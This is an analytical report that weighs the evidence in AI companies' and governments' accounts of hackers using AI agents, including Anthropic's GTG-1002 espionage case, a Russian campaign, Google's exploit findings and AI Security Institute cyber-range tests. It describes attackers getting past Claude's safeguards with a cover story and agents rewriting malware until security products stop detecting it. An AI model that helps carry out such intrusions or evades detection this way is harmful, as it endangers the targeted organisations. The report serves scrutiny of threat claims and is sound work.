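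Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology companies, research laboratories and others with which it had information-sharing agreements, but had not wanted to share them with the general public. Graham told Congress that the recipients included other leading AI companies. This partly answers Beaumont, because those organisations could use the indicators to look for the same attackers. But it does not help companies outside the agreements, and independent researchers still cannot check Anthropic's account. Other companies had published indicators in similar cases. OpenAI released a few in October 2024, and The Stack noted that the security company Volexity did so in October 2025 for a group that it believed was using language models.

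Beaumont also objected that the attackers' techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them. Anthropic largely agreed. Its report said that the group had relied "overwhelmingly" on open-source security-testing tools, and Graham told Congress that the campaign had produced no fundamentally new techniques. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), Anthropic staff later counted 30 techniques, about as many as they saw from dozens of users they rated as medium risk. They argued that the campaign was new because an AI agent had linked the techniques together. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and New York University, took the same view in Live Science, calling the attacks "trivial" but the AI's role in coordinating them alarming.

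Anthropic also argued that less experienced and poorly funded groups could now potentially carry out attacks like this one. The attackers' use of ordinary tools that anyone can download gives this claim some support. But Anthropic described GTG-1002 as well-resourced and professionally coordinated, and Klein said that building the framework had been hard. The case therefore shows what a capable group could do with Claude. A novice would need someone else to supply the framework, though that may not be a high barrier, since The Stack reported that ready-made software for connecting models to hacking tools was already easy to find.

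The small number of successful break-ins, a handful in about 30 attempts, is hard to interpret because Anthropic did not say how often a human team would have broken into the same organisations. For a spy agency, access to even one government network could justify the effort. Graham told Congress that the story was not about what the attack had accomplished, and described it as one data point in a trend. Seun Ajao, a lecturer in data science and AI at Manchester Metropolitan University, told Live Science that the low success rate and Claude's mistakes were among the details that made the account believable, although Ajao thought Anthropic had probably overstated the autonomy.

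Easterly wanted to see the prompts, code samples and failures, and to know how often people had to intervene. Anthropic had already partly answered the last point by estimating that people made four to six critical decisions, and Graham's testimony later added detail on how the company detected and identified the attackers. But Anthropic did not say how often Claude's results were wrong or how often operators had to make it repeat a task. Those numbers would be a much better measure of Claude's independence than request speeds. Anthropic could presumably have calculated at least some of them from its logs and published them without naming a victim.

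Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, asked why a Chinese state group would use Claude when it could have run a model privately, where no American company would see its prompts. She suspected that the group had wanted Anthropic to catch it, to show Washington what Chinese hackers could do. Graham said the attackers had probably chosen Claude simply because it was good at coding and at working as an agent.

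Graham's explanation fits the evidence better. The attackers hid their connections and spread their work over many accounts. A group that wanted publicity would probably not have gone to that trouble, though it might have done so to avoid an early ban. The group may also have been using Chinese models out of Anthropic's sight, whereas Saade assumes in his question that it relied on Claude alone.

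## 2026: later reports, independent tests and reasons to publish

In February 2026, three months after Anthropic described the GTG-1002 campaign, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that it had not yet observed government-backed groups achieving "breakthrough capabilities" with AI. Discussing tools that promise to create autonomous agents, it added that it had seen no evidence of such capabilities in real attacks. Google could easily have missed one campaign run on a competitor's model, but it also investigates break-ins for customers, so it would probably have come across some cases if many state groups had been working this way.

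### Google's evidence improves

By then Google could sometimes connect what hackers asked Gemini with what they did next. UNC6418, a group that Google has not linked to any government, used Gemini to look for email addresses and login details. Google soon saw the group send phishing messages to all of those accounts, in a campaign aimed at Ukraine and the defence sector. This is better evidence than prompts alone, but it does not show uplift, because the group might have found the same addresses with a search engine.

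In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group made the much stronger claim that attackers were moving towards "industrial-scale application" of AI. Its main new finding was a zero-day exploit, code that attacks a flaw unknown to the software's maker. Criminals planned to use it in a mass attack on a popular tool for managing computer systems. The exploit let someone with a valid password skip the second login check. Google warned the maker and thinks it may have prevented the attack.

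Google had "high confidence" that an AI model, though probably not Gemini, had helped to find the flaw and write the exploit. The script was laid out like a textbook example, with many explanatory notes and a severity score that the model had apparently invented. These features are good evidence that a model wrote the code, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked for a script. For the claim that a model helped to find the flaw, Google relied on the type of flaw. A programmer had built in an exception that contradicted the login rule, and Google argued that language models detect such contradictions more easily than older scanning tools do.

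The exploit is the best candidate for a novel capability in Google's reports, but it belonged to criminals. State hackers had shown "significant interest" in using AI to find flaws. APT45, a North Korean group, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check exploits for them. Google thought managing so many exploits would be impractical without AI, but it did not measure how much difference AI made.

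Google reported that a suspected Chinese group used two AI hacking tools, Hexstrike and Strix, against a Japanese technology company and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. Hexstrike kept a record of what it had found and chose which scanning program to run next, which resembles the way GTG-1002 connected Claude to ordinary security tools. Google competes with Anthropic and has its own sources, so its report is useful support for the claim that state hackers were using agents, although the link to China was only suspected. Google said that the agents looked for weak points and checked them, but it did not say whether the group broke in or how often people had to step in.

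Malware that calls a model had also advanced. PROMPTSTEAL had sent the same requests from every computer, but PROMPTSPY, an Android program that ESET discovered, sends Gemini a description of the phone's screen and receives instructions on where to tap or swipe, so it can respond to the device it is on. Google did not link PROMPTSPY to a government. It did link two other "AI-enabled" programs to suspected Russian hackers attacking Ukraine, but a model had only written filler code to disguise them, such as 32 checks of the computer's daylight saving setting in one program. Google was using the label more loosely than in November 2025, when most of the malware it listed called a model while running.

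### A Russian campaign that two companies described

Anthropic's best-supported case of state hackers using AI came in September 2026, when *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described a group, labelled GTG-20006, that had targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. This time Anthropic published indicators of compromise, which critics had asked for after the GTG-1002 report. Microsoft (2026) had already described the same method of attack on 31 July, under the name CaptiveCrunch.

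| | Microsoft, July 2026 | Anthropic, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Name for the group | Storm-2945 | GTG-20006 |
| Link to Russia | Part of Midnight Blizzard, judging by its techniques and victims | "Consistent with public reporting" that links it to Midnight Blizzard |
| Way in | Wi-Fi networks at hotels and similar venues | At least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi |
| Malware | Poses as "Cloud Sync Service"; blocks updates to Windows' antivirus software | Includes "CloudSyncSvc"; blocks security updates |
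| Role of AI | Supported "a significant portion" of operations | Automated much of the work from phishing to data theft |

The American and British governments attribute Midnight Blizzard to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. Microsoft's and Anthropic's judgements about the group are not fully independent, because Microsoft thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for their help and Anthropic referred to earlier public reporting. But Microsoft studied the malware and the hijacked networks directly, and it published addresses and file fingerprints that others could check. It also credited the security company ReliaQuest with reporting part of the activity on 23 July. The evidence that this campaign happened is therefore much stronger than the public evidence for GTG-1002.

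There is less evidence for how much of it AI carried out. According to Anthropic, the group's agents checked whether security products detected its malware, then rewrote and rebuilt the malware until the products no longer detected it. People mostly intervened to adjust the agents' instructions. Microsoft saw the group changing its main spying program quickly, which fits this account, but a busy team of programmers could have done the same. Microsoft's most specific sign of AI was the style of the comments in one program, which it thought a model might have written. Microsoft did not explain what "a significant portion" meant.

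Anthropic argued that attackers could now, "at least in theory", get past new defences faster than defenders could build them. It did not say how long a rebuild took or how often one worked, or estimate what GTG-20006 would have achieved without Claude. Midnight Blizzard was capable long before language models, and Microsoft noted that one of the campaign's phishing methods did not appear fundamentally new.

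Anthropic also said that GTG-1002's methods had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. One example was GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates and targeted about fifty organisations. Its agents searched around the clock for flaws in network equipment and produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month. The case supports Anthropic's prediction that smaller groups would copy the campaign, although one of the students had already interned at a security company. Anthropic called the operation espionage but did not say that a government had ordered it. It also warned that the report's cases were the most notable it had found and "aren't typical misuse".

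OpenAI's evidence from 2026 is less useful for checking these claims. In February, OpenAI wrote that attackers typically combined AI with more traditional tools, such as websites and social media accounts. The eight case studies in the full report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), covered scams, propaganda and one case of "virtual targeting", and none was labeled as hacking.

### The 832 banned accounts

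In June 2026, Anthropic tried to measure whether misuse was becoming more serious overall, which single cases cannot show. Guru and colleagues analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, and gave each a risk score from 0 to 100. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of that period to 56.1% in the second.

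Anthropic's own score adds together the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible harm, so an account can score highly even if no one carried out an attack. The researchers included only accounts with enough detail to classify the techniques used, and acknowledged that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

Better detection could have a large effect on the share of cases that are serious. Suppose 150 serious and 150 minor offenders use Claude in each half-year. If Anthropic catches 50 of the serious ones and 100 of the minor ones in the first half, 33% of its cases are serious. If it catches 120 serious and 95 minor offenders in the second half, the share rises to 56%, even though the mix of offenders is the same.

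Some of the underlying data point to a real but modest change. Requests related to exploring accounts inside a network became more common, while requests for help with phishing became less common. The median account used 16 techniques in both halves. Using Claude to move from one computer to another inside a network was the strongest marker of a high score, but only 54 of the 832 accounts did so. The researchers gave no separate figure for state hackers, so the study cannot show whether that group changed faster or slower than criminals.

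### What the models could do in tests

Tests by outsiders avoid some of these problems because everyone knows which tasks the models received. Since late 2024, the UK government's AI Security Institute has tracked the length of hacking tasks that models can complete on their own. According to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends.

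Google's calm report of January 2025 came about nine months before its announcement of a "new operational phase". In that time, the tasks would become a little over twice as long if their length doubled every eight months, and nearly four times as long if it doubled every 4.7 months. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, found a similar pace in a study with ten security professionals. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the firm estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, which implies a threefold increase over the same nine months. Models were therefore becoming substantially better at hacking while the companies' claims were growing.

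The institute also uses cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to break into from start to finish. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that imitates a small and weakly defended company. If the models of autumn 2025 could not finish such an attack alone, GTG-1002's framework and the people approving each stage probably mattered more than readers might infer from the "80 to 90 percent" figure. That would also help to explain why most of the group's attempts failed.

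Progress after that was fast. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that two OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy, the institute's hardest range, in every completed run. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. Zero Energy has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a way in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

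The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and nobody was defending the network. A setup error also gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, according to Thesis9. The result shows that the model could find and follow a route through a reasonably secure network without human help, but not that the public version would carry out such an attack or that the model would go undetected in a company whose staff respond to alerts.

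These limits matter less for some attackers than for others. GTG-1002 got past Claude's safeguards with a cover story. Hackers can also run an open-weight model, which no company can cut off. The AI Security Institute found in mid-2026 that such models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, though it warned that they might take longer to match the latest gains. Active defenders are harder to get around, and a test without them probably overstates a model's chances against a well-protected target.

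*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, supports the finding of a sharp recent improvement. Irregular's tests included challenges on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of those rated hard, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top "Elite" category.

Nobody could have used these newer models in 2025, so their results are weak evidence of what Claude did for GTG-1002. They do support Anthropic's forecast that such attacks would become easier.

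### Attacks outside the laboratory

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) hears from hacked organisations, whichever AI model the attackers used. For much of 2026, real attacks did not keep pace with the test results. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that in September software makers were fixing flaws at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks.

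Two months later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It blamed freely available hacking frameworks combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access. But the agency added that none of the weaknesses under attack were new, and that the agents' tools gave typical attackers no new capability, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). OpenAI and Google had said something similar in 2024 and early 2025, though the attacks had since become faster, cheaper and more persistent.

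A week later, the NCSC responded to the Zero Energy result with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. Neither statement singled out state hackers, and the two are compatible because the first was about past attacks and the second was about what the newest models could do.

### What companies gain and risk by publishing

The security researcher Daniel Card dismissed Anthropic's GTG-1002 report as marketing. Companies do have commercial reasons to publish. Microsoft's account of CaptiveCrunch lists the Microsoft products that detect the malware and promotes its AI security agents. Google's May report advertises Big Sleep and CodeMender, its AI tools for finding and fixing flaws. Google's February report opened with attempts to copy Gemini by questioning it at length. These attempts are mainly a problem for Google's business, and Google said they do not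 typically put ordinary users at risk.

Threat reports can also help a company influence policy. In October 2025, OpenAI presented its work against misuse as a defence of democratic values and pointed to its submission to the White House, according to IT Brew (2025). Anthropic gave evidence to Congress a month after its espionage report. Publicising the discovery of Chinese spies can help a company that wants lawmakers to see it as both technically advanced and responsible.

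But publishing such a report also carries risks. A company that reports a break-in carried out with its model has admitted in writing that its safeguards failed, and a victim's lawyers or a regulator could use the admission. Governments may also decide that the model is too dangerous to sell. According to Lawfare, the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. The order came too late to affect what companies published in 2025, but it may have influenced later reports. In September 2026, Anthropic stressed that none of its misuse cases involved its strongest model families, Fable and Mythos, apart from one case of illicit copying. That may well be true, but the claim was also useful to Anthropic after the June order.

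AI companies chose whether to publish the cases they reported in 2025, and how much to tell, because the law did not require these reports. California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025, between Anthropic's extortion report and its espionage report, but took effect only in January 2026. Its duty to report incidents within 15 days would probably not have covered GTG-1002 even if it had been in force. The law requires reports of "critical safety incidents", such as deaths or injuries after a company loses control of a model, or harm from a catastrophic risk. For a cyberattack, catastrophic risk means a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a model acting without meaningful human oversight. Anthropic reported nothing on that scale, and people had approved the main steps of the operation. New York's RAISE Act has a 72-hour deadline, but it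 also covers critical safety incidents and does not take effect until January 2027.

### Different claims in the same autumn

Commercial interest does not seem to have decided what the reports claimed, since companies in similar positions made different claims. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell general-purpose models and coding agents, compete for the same customers and want governments to trust them. But in October 2025 OpenAI reported no new offensive capabilities from its models, and five weeks later Anthropic reported a largely autonomous spying campaign. Google had a security business to promote in both January and November 2025, but only its November report announced a new phase.

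More likely, the companies had seen different kinds of use and judged them by different standards. Incentives better explain differences in emphasis, such as the dramatic opening of Google's main November report. Anthropic has built much of its reputation on warning about AI's dangers, which gave it more reason than OpenAI to stress how independently its model had worked. But it also disclosed Claude's mistakes, which would be unusual in an advertisement.

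Selective publication is harder to rule out, because nobody outside the companies can compare the cases they published with the ones they did not. OpenAI could have found a case like GTG-1002 and left it out, or Anthropic could have found many unremarkable cases and published the most striking.
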